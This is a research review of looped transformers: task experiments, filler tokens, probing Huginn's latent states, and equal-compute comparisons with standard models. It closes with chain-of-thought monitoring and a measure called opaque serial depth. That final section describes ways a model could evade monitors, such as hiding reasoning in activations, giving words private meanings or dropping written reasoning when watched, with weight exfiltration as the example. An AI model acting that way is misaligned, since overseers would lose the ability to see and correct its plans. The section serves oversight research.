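| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 12 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 85.8% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 97.2% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 100.0% | 96.6% |

In adding lists of numbers, a single layer looped 12 times almost matched 12 different layers with a twelfth of the parameters. It also scored 99.9% on lists of 24 numbers, a length that never occurred in training. Depth helped in practice, even though adding a list of numbers is in TC0 and so, in theory, the depth doesn't need to grow with the list.

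In a second task, p-hop induction, the model must hop backwards through a string of letters. Starting from the last letter, it finds the most recent earlier copy of that letter and moves to the letter right after that copy. It then repeats this hop from the new position. In DBADCA, the last A leads back to the first A and then to the D after it. That D leads back to the first D and then to B, so the answer after two hops is B.

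On strings of 256 letters with 32 hops, one layer scored 49.0%. One layer looped six times scored 99.5%, and six different layers scored 99.6%. Following the hops one at a time would take 32 rounds, so these models must also have learned a shortcut. The known construction doubles the number of hops in each round and needs seven loops for 32 hops, one more than the trained models had.

The third task was a symbolic version of school mathematics problems. Each problem defines variables in terms of one another, such as a = 4, b = a and c = 2b + a, and asks for the value of one of them modulo 7. Random guessing is correct about 14% of the time. The models used vectors of 128 numbers and were trained on around 4 million problems.

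| Effective depth | Distinct layers | Looped layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | |
| 2 | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 66.9% to 69.9% |
| 8 | 73.2% | 71.6% to 73.6% |

Here too, accuracy depended mostly on effective depth and little on whether the layers were distinct or looped. Going from four to eight layers raised accuracy by only a few points and left more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so something other than depth was limiting these models.

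### Problems longer than those in training

A looped model can run more loops on a harder problem, but this helps only if it has learned a procedure that keeps working past the training range. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* tested this with models that repeat a single layer and have under a million parameters. A learned gate mixes each new state with the old one and initially keeps about 88% of the old state.

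The first task was graph connectivity. The model was trained on paths of one to five links, using five to eight loops. Given enough loops, it was perfect on paths of up to eight links, but at ten it did no better than chance. It needed exactly N loops for a path of N links, and with one fewer its accuracy fell to chance. The design guarantees that it needs at least N, because a mask lets each point attend only to the points it links to, so information can move only one link per loop. The match between loops and links is therefore not evidence that training discovered a step-by-step method. The model did learn a rule it could reuse, since it succeeded on paths longer than those it was trained on. That rule broke down at ten links, where the failure can't be explained by a lack of loops because extra ones were available.

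Other tasks had no such mask. A model trained on true-or-false formulas with up to eight levels of nesting scored over 90% on formulas with 14 levels. Its accuracy didn't fall when it ran for 24 loops, although training had used at most 16.

Another model answered questions about family relations from shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", with misleading sentences mixed in. For chains of five relations, the longest in training, accuracy rose from 63.8% with one loop to 81.7% with 12, and was 80.6% with 20. Extra loops also improved accuracy on chains of six and seven relations. A single application of a layer can't follow five relations one after another, so much of the 63.8% probably comes from other cues in the text, despite efforts to remove them.

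The training signal had a large effect. These models received a loss only on the answer after the last loop. A graph model that received a loss on its answer after every loop learned to guess early. It scored about 73% on 12-link paths after a single loop, before any information from the far end of the path could have arrived, so it must have been using statistical cues such as the number of links in the graph. With enough loops to follow the whole path, its accuracy on long paths fell to about 50%.

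*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recall facts stored in their parameters and combine them. Ordinary transformers trained from scratch struggled to combine more facts in a row than they had in training. Looped transformers succeeded when they ran more loops at test time, but too many loops made their predictions worse again, which limited how many facts they could combine. The formula model had no such problem up to 24 loops, so whether extra loops do harm depends on the design and the task.

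### Training models to use filler dots

Filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel but add no serial depth. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a model can learn to use this extra parallel computation. Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because the sums 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

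The dots can do this in parallel, using about n² dots for n items instead of one for each of the roughly n³ triples. In one layer, each dot adds a different pair of items. In the next, it is used to find a third item that completes the triple.

The model was a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters, trained on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit items, it scored 100% with dots. A model without dots scored 66%, close to chance, even after 25 passes through the training data instead of five. Both versions succeeded on lists of six items. With eight items, the dots helped only when each item had at least six digits, so the task has to require more computation than the model can do without them.

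To test whether a trained model used the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze it and retrained only its last attention layer with some of the dots removed. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots kept and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version of the task that needs no dots, 2% of them were enough, so the retrained layer wasn't just solving the problem itself.

The model learned to use the dots only from a particular mix of training data. Half the examples contained dots, and the other half contained a written solution that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Each sum can be computed without knowing the others, so the model can do the same computation at the dots. When it was trained only on examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs on lists of 14 items.

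In eight of nine runs, models trained on more natural written solutions gained nothing from dots either. These solutions checked a triple one digit at a time and moved on to the next digit only if the sum so far was zero. Each step depends on the one before, so a model can't use dots to carry out the steps in parallel.

A second task used a less artificial filler, the repeated question. The model had to count pairs that added up to zero before all the digits were shifted, and the key for undoing the shift came only at the end of the input. It scored 78.7% when answering immediately, 93.6% with the repeated question and 95.1% with written steps. The repetition helps because the model can process each item again, now knowing the key.

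Most reasoning in ordinary text resembles the solutions in which each step depends on earlier ones more than it resembles the fixed lists of sums. This may be why commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from filler tokens. Later models could still learn to use them, because reinforcement learning can reward a hidden method that no text demonstrates.

### Storing facts and reasoning with them

Because looping adds no parameters, it shouldn't let a model memorise much more. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured memory and reasoning separately in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*. They call the extra layer applications virtual logical depth.

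One experiment measured memory by training models on a fixed sequence of 640,000 random numbers, each with 50,257 possible values. Such a sequence can't be compressed and contains about 10 million bits. The amount a model stored was calculated from how much training reduced its uncertainty about each next number. At both 5 million and 20 million parameters, models stored almost the same amount whether they ran their layers once, twice or three times. This held whether they repeated each layer in place, repeated the whole stack, or ran the stack forwards and then backwards.

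One experiment measured reasoning with school mathematics problems in English that take exactly 15 operations to solve. Applying the layers of a four-layer model with 50 million parameters twice instead of once raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 62.05%. The models wrote out their solutions, so the loops added depth on top of written steps, and the result doesn't show that loops can replace those steps.

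The memory test has two weaknesses. It measures how confident the predictions are, so a confident wrong prediction counts as stored information. Also, if the larger models trained on the same sequence as the small ones, they could have memorised all of it without looping, leaving nothing for loops to add. At the usual estimate of two bits per parameter, a model with 20 million parameters could hold about 40 million bits. The result for the 5-million-parameter models doesn't have this second problem, because the sequence is about as long as they can hold.

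Saunshi and colleagues found a similar but less sharp split in language models with about a billion parameters. Looping four layers six times closed about half of the gap between four layers without looping and 24 distinct layers on questions that test memorised facts, and about three quarters of it on mathematical word problems. Looping can evidently help a model retrieve or use facts, even if it doesn't increase how many the model can store.

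### From single-task models to language models

Success in these experiments is informative about larger models because it shows that ordinary gradient descent can find a method that uses the added steps, though not that it typically does. Saunshi and colleagues say they picked the best of three runs because they wanted to know what the models could express, and Merrill and Sabharwal did much the same.

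A failure in these experiments is much weaker evidence than a success, because a change in training can reverse it. Models without written steps seemed unable to handle long lists of permutations until they were trained on gradually longer lists. Filler dots seemed useless until the training data included the right written solutions. Large models are also wider than any of the models tested and have far more varied training, so a failure at 34 million parameters doesn't show that a large model would fail too.

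The measured coefficients don't carry over to language models either. Merrill and Sabharwal's depth formula implies that a 100-layer model can compose about 18 million permutations in one pass. A 100-layer language model shouldn't be expected to do this, because it has to use the same layers for everything else it does and has probably never been trained to compose permutations without writing out the steps.

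*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions such as (9 + 8) × 2. Huginn had to answer immediately, using 16 loops, or 68 layer applications, and got 19% right. By comparison, Saunshi and colleagues' single layer, with under a million parameters and 12 loops, adds 32 three-digit numbers almost perfectly. Huginn clearly has enough depth for two operations on single digits, but it probably lacks training in doing this kind of arithmetic without writing out the steps.

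### Whether loops correspond to reasoning steps

A model could carry out one step of a calculation per loop, as in the theoretical constructions, or it could form a rough answer early and use later loops to refine it. Lu and colleagues looked for the step-by-step pattern in Huginn by decoding its internal vectors into words.

The logit lens and the coda lens both decode Huginn's intermediate vectors into words. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a vector as if it came from the last layer. The coda lens first passes the vector through Huginn's two closing layers. Which one works depends on which layer of the loop the vector comes from. After the fourth and last layer of the core, the logit lens gives unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gives digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gives mostly digits, and the coda lens gives general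 words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only one decoder could easily conclude that a readable state was meaningless.

If a model calculates 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, 6 should become prominent before 7. Lu and colleagues tracked the intermediate and final results in 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, using the best decoder for each layer. Both results rose together within the first few loops, with the final result usually ranked higher. Around the sixth loop, their order reversed in most questions. This could mean that the model was re-evaluating the answer using the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues didn't test that.

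They also varied the number of loops on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that extra loops raised Huginn's accuracy much less than written steps did. Without written steps, accuracy rose from 3.11% with four loops to 4.93% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256 loops. With written steps, the model scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking.

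The decoding result is weaker evidence. It comes from a small set of very short problems, and decoding can detect an intermediate result only if the vector encodes it the same way as an output word. Lu and colleagues accept that a hidden chain of thought could exist in a form their tools would miss.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found more structure in the same model, Huginn, with a different test. They gave it 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and ran 30 loops. After each loop, they passed the state through the closing layers to get the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The coda lens can read these states, and Huginn's training with random numbers of loops prepared the closing layers to receive them.

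At first the model spread probability over all four options. Then one option took the lead, often a wrong one that resembled the question. Asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye found reversals in 32% of cases, counting one when an option led for at least three loops and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. The undecided phase lasted 54% longer with plausible wrong options than when they replaced those with obviously unrelated ones.

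In 72% of reversals, the option the model gave up was the wrong one most similar to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so the fairer comparison is one in three, which is still far below 72%.

The claim that reversals correct errors is less well supported. Only 52% of them ended on the right answer, so nearly half went from one wrong option to another. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy with a reversal than without, so accuracy without one was at most about 39%, on questions where guessing gives 25%. Reversals may also be more common on questions that the model can answer.

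The two studies of Huginn are compatible. Lu and colleagues looked for the intermediate result of a calculation and found little sign that it appeared before the final answer. Cui and Ye tracked which final answer the model favoured, which can change many times without any intermediate result appearing. A person can therefore read which answer Huginn currently favours, but neither study explains why it favours that answer.

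*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used a family of decoders, each aimed at the state after a particular loop. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Tokyo was readable in Huginn by the second or third loop and stayed in the state through all 16. Each decoder worked only for the one or two loops before its target, so the state's encoding of the same answer keeps changing. In Ouro, which loops its whole stack of layers, the content disappeared at the end of each loop and the next loop derived it again. Answers to harder questions became readable later in both models. For an easy question, most of the loops apparently maintain or recompute an answer the model already has.

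### Testing steps by changing them

Decoding shows what information a state contains, but not whether the model uses it. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested this by changing the states of models trained to follow links through a graph. The experimenters made pairs of graphs that differ only at one depth, where they swapped the destinations of a link on the path to the answer and a link on a decoy path. They then copied the internal state at some step from a run on one graph into a run on the other.

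If the model follows one link per step, copying in a state from the other graph should change nothing when that state precedes the altered link, because the model will still read the link in its own graph. Copying in a state from after the link should produce the other graph's answer. Changes nearer the end of the path should therefore take effect at later steps. Of three designs tested on problems of up to eight links, only Bottleneck-latent strongly showed this pattern. Full-latent, which also passes on internal states, did not, and neither did a control with pause tokens. Training therefore doesn't always produce a step-by-step search, even when a design makes one possible by feeding internal states back.

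Models can also be trained to make their hidden steps readable. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) add blank positions to the input, one for each token of a worked solution, and loop the model over all of them in parallel. They train each position to predict its token of the solution. With 3 billion parameters, their model, LOTUS, matched ordinary chain of thought and finished the reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. Applying the output matrix to the blank positions after the last loop recovers the steps of the worked solution, and sometimes valid alternatives.

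The LOTUS result seems to conflict with the graph experiment, in which a loss after every loop taught the model to guess. But that loss required the graph model to give the final answer before it could have computed it, whereas LOTUS has to produce the intermediate steps and can use all its loops to do so. The readable steps in LOTUS are also spread across positions at the end of the computation, so they don't show what happened from one loop to the next.

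The states in LOTUS are readable because it was trained on human-written solutions. Training a model only to get the right answer does not reward readable states in this way. Even when a step is readable, the answer may not depend on it. Replacing a decoded step with a different one and checking whether the answer changes to match would test this directly.

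## Loops against distinct layers at equal cost

On single tasks, one looped layer with a fraction of the parameters nearly matched a stack of distinct layers. But a language model also has to store a lot of knowledge, and its developer could use the computation for the extra loops on more distinct layers or more training text instead. Which design performs better therefore depends on whether the comparison holds parameters, computation per token, total training computation or KV cache size equal.

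### Twelve layers three times, or 36 layers once

A 12-layer model that runs its layers three times stores a third as many layer weights as a 36-layer model of the same width. Both apply 36 layers to every token, so they need about the same computation. Both also cache 36 sets of keys and values per token, unless the looped model shares them across loops.

At equal parameters, the baseline for the looped model is an unlooped 12-layer model, which uses a third of the computation per token. At equal computation per token, or equal cache, the baseline is the 36-layer model, which has three times the layer weights. If only total training computation has to match, another baseline is an unlooped 12-layer model trained on three times as much text. That model still needs only a third of the computation to run.

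*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) compares a looped 12-layer model with unlooped models of 12 and 36 layers. In the looped model, each layer could repeat up to three times before the next one started, with a learned rule for when to stop. The 12-layer models had about 200 million parameters, and all the models were trained on 14 billion tokens. The mathematics column below gives the number of bits a model needs per byte of the benchmark answers, so lower is better.

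| Model | Stored layers | Layer applications per token | Commonsense accuracy | Mathematics, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, unlooped | 12 | 12 | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to three loops | 12 | up to 36 | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 36 layers, unlooped | 36 | 36 | 52.3% | 1.801 |

Looped models do better than models with distinct layers on both mathematics and commonsense when parameters are equal. When computation is equal, they do about 6% better on mathematics but 2.2 points worse on commonsense. The mathematics figure measures how well a model predicts the answers, not how many problems it solves. These results fit the earlier finding that loops help a model reason but don't let it memorise more. Raising the maximum number of loops from five to seven made little difference, changing the mathematics figure from 1.737 to 1.659.

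To make up for the missing storage, Frey and colleagues added memory banks, tables of learned vectors that the layers can search with attention. The banks held 1,024 vectors for each layer and 512 shared ones, about 10 million parameters. In the best of three versions, commonsense accuracy rose to 51.1% and the mathematics figure fell to 1.616. A wider 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation as the version with memory scored 53.5% on commonsense. Measured against that model, the gap was 2.4 points, slightly larger than before, although Frey and colleagues conclude that memory closes some of the commonsense gap.

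Schwethelm and colleagues fitted a scaling law for average prediction loss to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. According to the summary in *SMELT* (2026), running a block r times is worth about r^0.46 distinct blocks. Three runs are therefore worth about 1.66 distinct blocks, so 12 layers looped three times have the capacity of about 20 distinct layers but use as much compute as 36. By this measure, distinct layers are clearly better for the same compute if there is enough memory to store them.

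Training on more text can be an even stronger alternative to looping than adding distinct layers. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) trained 113-million-parameter models from scratch with a loop that raised training computation by 22%.

| Model | Training tokens | Relative training computation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped | 1.50 billion | 1.00 | 3.308 |
| Looped | 1.50 billion | 1.22 | 3.289 |
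| Unlooped, 16 distinct layers | 1.50 billion | 1.22 | 3.268 |
| Unlooped, more text | 1.83 billion | 1.22 | 3.250 |

Sukthanker and Cameron found that looping improved on the unlooped model, but that using the same computation for more distinct layers helped more, and using it to train on more text helped most. Their first model was trained on only about 13 tokens per parameter, fewer than the roughly 20 that a well-known scaling study recommends for dense models, so extra text probably helped more here than it would in a longer run.

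### Huginn, Ouro and the size of a fair competitor

Huginn's developers varied only the number of loops, so the stored parameters stayed fixed. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that Huginn's score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, largely levels off after about eight loops. Its scores on GSM8K's math problems and the HumanEval programming test improve with more loops. With eight loops, Huginn applies 36 layers instead of the usual 132, so nearly three quarters of the usual layer applications add almost nothing on HellaSwag. The gain on GSM8K also depends on written steps, because without them Huginn scored below 5% at every loop count.

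Sukthanker and Cameron note that Ouro, pretrained on 7.7 trillion tokens, performs comparably to standard models several times its size. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that four loops take about four times the computation of a single pass. The fair comparison for the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro is therefore a standard model with about 10.4 billion parameters. Comparisons between models from different developers can't isolate the effect of looping, because the models' training data also differ.

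By the same reasoning, Gao and colleagues compare Huginn with a model that has 112 billion parameters. This comparison is too harsh because they multiply all 3.5 billion of Huginn's parameters by 32, although only the core repeats. Huginn's developers estimated the equivalent size at 32 billion parameters.

Bae and colleagues compared Mixture-of-Recursions, which lets some tokens leave the loop early, with standard transformers at equal training computation. According to Raschka, the standard transformer was best at 135 million parameters, but larger Mixture-of-Recursions models caught up and often did better, mainly at the smaller training budgets. At the largest budget, several of the designs were very close. Skipping loops for some tokens leaves computation for processing more text, which may explain part of the advantage.

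### Buying back the lost parameters

A dense looped model can't match a standard one on both computation and parameters, because looping adds computation and narrowing the model to offset this removes parameters. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this conflict. Their feed-forward networks have many separate parts, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Adding experts increases the stored parameters but barely changes the computation per token.

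*SMELT*, a study by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, matched looped models to standard ones in computation per token, stored parameters and KV cache size at the same time. One of its standard models has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications. To offset the extra applications, the researchers shortened the vectors to 1,056 numbers. This removed parameters, so they raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to recover them. The two models then differed by 2.9% in computation, 0.4% in parameters and less than 4% in cache size.

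The study also compared looping with making the model deeper within the same budgets. This comparison used smaller models, with about 200 million active parameters (those used for any one token).

| Design | Layer applications | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 distinct layers | 12 | 1.9445 |
| 18 distinct layers | 18 | 1.9542 |
| 12 layers, middle six run twice | 18 | 1.9257 |
| 12 layers, middle six run three times | 24 | 1.9385 |
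| 12 layers, middle six run four times | 30 | 1.9360 |

Eighteen distinct layers did worse than 12, because the model had to be narrower to fit them. Twelve layers looped for 18 applications did better than both. So looping helped where adding distinct layers did not, at least at this size. The researchers suggest that shared layers are easier to train because they also receive gradients from their later runs, which are closer to the output. Each design had only one training run, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

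The researchers then trained 16 matched pairs of models, the largest with 54 billion parameters outside the embedding tables, on up to 215 billion tokens. From fitted scaling curves, they estimate that looping reaches the same loss with 6.8% to 10.0% less training computation at a budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 14.7% to 18.0% less at 10²¹. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 1% to 22% at the smaller budget and from 8% to 28% at the larger. The curves suggest that the saving keeps growing at larger budgets, but at 10²² operations, beyond the range of the experiments, two of the three intervals extend down to zero.

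The looped models also scored higher on a suite of 22 tasks in 83 of 96 comparisons. These comparisons are not fully independent, because each of the 16 pairs was compared at six stages of training. Code improved the most among the kinds of text tested. None of the three budgets accounts for the time each token takes, and 18 layer applications in sequence can be slower than 12 even when the total arithmetic is the same.

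The second run seems to help a model find relevant information in its context. In *SMELT*'s looped models, attention in the second run shifted from the first tokens of the text, which often attract attention whatever they contain, towards tokens with relevant content. *UpLoop* (2026) tested this by hiding values from the second run. Hiding the value needed for an answer left accuracy 14.5 points lower than hiding an unrelated value in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and 8.6 points lower in a 760-million-parameter model.

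*UpLoop* also offers a way to offset the extra training computation that loops require in dense models. Training starts with a shallow network, which takes less computation to run, and the computation saved is used for looping later. With the same parameters, training text and training computation as a standard model, the looped model did better at all three sizes tested. The loops still have to run whenever someone uses the finished model, so the two models' computation is matched only during training.

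*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) reports gains from looping with 400 billion training tokens. At 700 million parameters, the looped model was 1.7 times as token-efficient as OLMo3, a standard design. In a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, looping raised accuracy over ten tasks by 2.1 points. Comparing models by training tokens favours looping, because looped models use more computation per token. But Bai also found a way to generate text without running every loop in full for each token. With this method, a looped model of about 113 million parameters took 997 milliseconds, compared with 1,001 for the standard model.

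### Loopie and equal training time

Gao and colleagues matched models by measured time per training step instead of the amount of arithmetic. Their largest model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion for each token. It runs each of its 27 layers twice in a row. They compared it with their own reproduction of a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

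Storing fewer layers reduces the memory needed for intermediate results during training. Each chip can then process twice as many texts at once, which uses the hardware more efficiently. Gao and colleagues used the time saved to train wider layers. They estimate that Loopie does about 1.42 times as much computation per token as the standard model in the same training time.

In training on 800 billion tokens, Loopie at first trailed the standard model on the average of eight benchmarks, then overtook it after about 600 billion and stayed ahead. Looped models also did better in four smaller comparisons, against standard models with 0.15 to 1 billion parameters. This is the relevant comparison for a developer who rents chips by the hour, but it is weaker evidence about the architecture itself, because the match in cost depends on the training software and hardware. The efficiency gain comes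 entirely from larger training batches, so Loopie still needs about 42% more computation per token when in use.

Short experiments may underrate looping, because the lead changed so late in training. Frey and colleagues trained their models for 14 billion tokens, and Sukthanker and Cameron trained their small models for less than 2 billion. The best order of repetition also changed late. In a 6-billion-parameter Loopie, repeating each layer in place was worse than repeating the whole stack until about 1.2 trillion tokens, and better afterwards.

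### Adding loops to finished models

Running some of a trained model's layers again would avoid the need to pretrain a looped model. Simple repetition usually fails, because the later layers were trained on the output of a single run. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the change from each run by K, the number of runs. If g(x) is the output of a block of layers for the vector x, each run changes x to x + (g(x) − x)/K.

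Suppose that one run of the block would raise an entry from 10 to 14. With K = 2, each change is halved, so the first run raises the entry only to 12. If the block would again add 4 from there, the second run raises it to 14, close to the values the later layers were trained on, whereas plain repetition would produce 18. In practice the second change differs from the first because the block starts from an updated vector, and any improvement has to come from that difference.

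With this method, looping four middle layers raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, by 2.64 points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the largest gain on any test was 1.14 points. Chen and colleagues chose in advance which layers to loop in the larger model. For the smaller models, their main results show the best configuration in each model family, which biases those results in favour of looping.

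The Lithuanian company Digisensus tried the method on larger models in October 2026. In its *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, neither Qwen3.8-27B nor the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next improved. On all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, the best setting for the 27B model changed accuracy by −0.15 points, a difference well within chance. For Flash-Next, none of 34 settings made a significant difference.

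One apparent gain from looping came from the scoring. Flash-Next often begins its reply with "To" instead of an answer letter, and looping made every letter more likely, including the wrong ones. In one case the letters gained 7.75 points of probability in total, but the share that went to the correct letter rose by only 0.15 points. The questions mostly tested knowledge, and the model answered them without written reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on long calculations.

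Sukthanker and Cameron trained models to use added loops and tested them on mathematics. They compared each looped model with an unlooped version that had the same training. Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged 48.3% on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the loop and 44.2% without it. Loops brought no significant gain in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions.

Part of the small model's gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run past the token limit. A rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the limit requires no extra computation, and it raised the unlooped twin to about 54%, above the looped model without the rule. When both models used the rule, the looped one still led by 57.3% to 54.8% at equal computation. The tests left room for the larger models to improve, since the 9-billion-parameter model scored 7.9 points higher than the 4-billion one across five benchmarks. Sukthanker and Cameron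 estimated that a loop in the 4-billion model should add about 2.5 points to justify its extra computation, but the measured change was 0.0 ± 1.1 points.

*Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026), a developer's blog post from 4 December, reports a much larger gain. Titus looped 16 middle layers of Qwen4-35B-A3B, leaving its weights unchanged but adding a small adapter to connect the passes. The score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 48.3% to 66.7%. The score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose by 6.7 points to 93.3%, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. The programming gain is too large to dismiss as a couple of extra correct answers. But the scorecard compares the looped model with the original Qwen4, not with an unlooped model that has the same adapter training and a rule for finishing its answers. Sukthanker and Cameron's results show how much of a gain such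 an unlooped model can account for.

### Why recent models use two or three loops

Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, is much larger than earlier looped models. It has 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its layers twice. Z.ai says it is as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, notes that the announcement contains no benchmark scores for the model itself. The Russian news report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) describes a controlled comparison at 30 billion parameters, in which adding the loop to a pretrained model improved it markedly and increased total training computation by about 10%.

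Z.ai added the loop later because looped models trained from scratch had done worse than standard ones at equal computation. The Nanbeige lab found that looping from the start worked better than adding a loop later. That doesn't contradict Z.ai's result, because Nanbeige compared two ways of training a looped model, while Z.ai compared looped models with standard ones. Sukthanker and Cameron's failures at 4 and 9 billion parameters don't contradict it either. Their post-training used at most half a billion tokens, while most of the successful conversions they list used tens of billions.

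Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times. The company says this lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). No one has yet published a comparison of looped and standard models with equal budgets at the scale of GLM-5.4.

Huginn used 32 loops on average because its developers wanted users to be able to increase its computation after training. The recent models' developers have to justify every loop against other uses of the same computation. Under Schwethelm and colleagues' law, a second run of a block is worth 0.38 of a distinct block, a third 0.28 and a fourth 0.23. If the law held that far, the 32nd would be worth 0.07 but take as much computation as the second. In *SMELT*, models with more than two loops did worse because they had to be narrower to keep total computation the same. Gao and colleagues also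 found the largest benefit at two loops, and the Nanbeige lab decided that a third wasn't worth the extra computation.

Some of this decline may be fixable. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline in mixture-of-experts models to two faults: the vectors grow with every loop, and the routers keep selecting the same experts, so later loops repeat much of the earlier work. Their design, LOOM, limits this growth, feeds the input in again at every loop and gives each loop its own router. They tested it on models with about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than Loopie or GLM-5.4.

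The best number of loops also depends on the budget and the task. Prairie and colleagues found that for a fixed number of parameters, the best loop count rises with training computation. A developer with limited memory and plenty of computation would therefore choose more loops than were used in *SMELT*. Average loss may also understate the value of extra loops, because it counts every token equally and most tokens don't need a long calculation. Huginn's HellaSwag score levels off at far fewer loops than its GSM8K score, which is consistent with this explanation.

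Two loops therefore seem to be the best use of compute in today's pretraining, but they don't seem to be a fixed limit of the architecture. The evidence for two comes from *SMELT* and Gao and colleagues, who both compared loop counts in models with about 200 to 250 million active parameters and applied the result to larger ones. A much better test of whether the limit lasts would be to compare two, four and eight loops at equal compute in a model with tens of billions of parameters, on problems that need many sequential steps.

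## Calculating how much serial work fits between readable tokens

Every added loop puts more unreadable computation between one written token and the next. That matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such monitoring can work: models have to reason in writing on hard enough tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to.

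The tendency may not last, because a penalty for long reasoning could train it away and a model that detects someone is reading could override it. The necessity comes from the architecture, because a standard transformer has to pass a long enough chain of steps through the text. Models also learn to write from human text, so people can usually understand what they write. If a dangerous project, such as secretly copying a model's weights to an outside computer, takes long planning, some of that planning should be readable.

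Korbak and colleagues describe limits to this argument. The readable reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations, the vectors inside the network. A model could also give words private meanings. Some harmful actions take little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with important tasks. The argument also covers fewer tasks as more reasoning fits into a single forward pass.

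### Counting gates instead of layers

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. They don't measure it in layers because it's unclear what should count as a layer. A rescaling step, for example, could be its own layer or part of another.

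The calculation treats the network as a circuit of simple arithmetic gates. A gate can add two numbers, multiply them, or take the larger or smaller one. It can also apply a function to one number, such as a square root or an exponential. Each gate counts as one step, but gates can run in parallel, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. All numbers have the same fixed precision, because using very precise numbers could allow more work in each step.

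Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output.

| Part of the network | Steps in a row | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), set negative results to zero (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply four values by weights (1), add the four products (2), set negative results to zero (1) | 4 |
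| Output | Multiply four values by weights (1), add the four products (2) | 3 |

The total depth is 9. With eight neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, both sums would take three steps instead of two, and the depth would be 11.

Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without this size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would cap the depth at the number of input values, however many steps the network took. Current transformers have far more input values than steps, so the limit matters mainly for much deeper designs that may come later.

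The last step is to mark the readable nodes, which in a standard language model are the tokens in the prompt and the model's output. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any computation that produces a readable node from other readable nodes. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 forward passes in a row, but each pass starts from readable tokens and ends in one, so the model's opaque serial depth is that of the single pass with the longest context.

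### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this calculation by hand for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the context, which can reach about 32,000 for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Bound at full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
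| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

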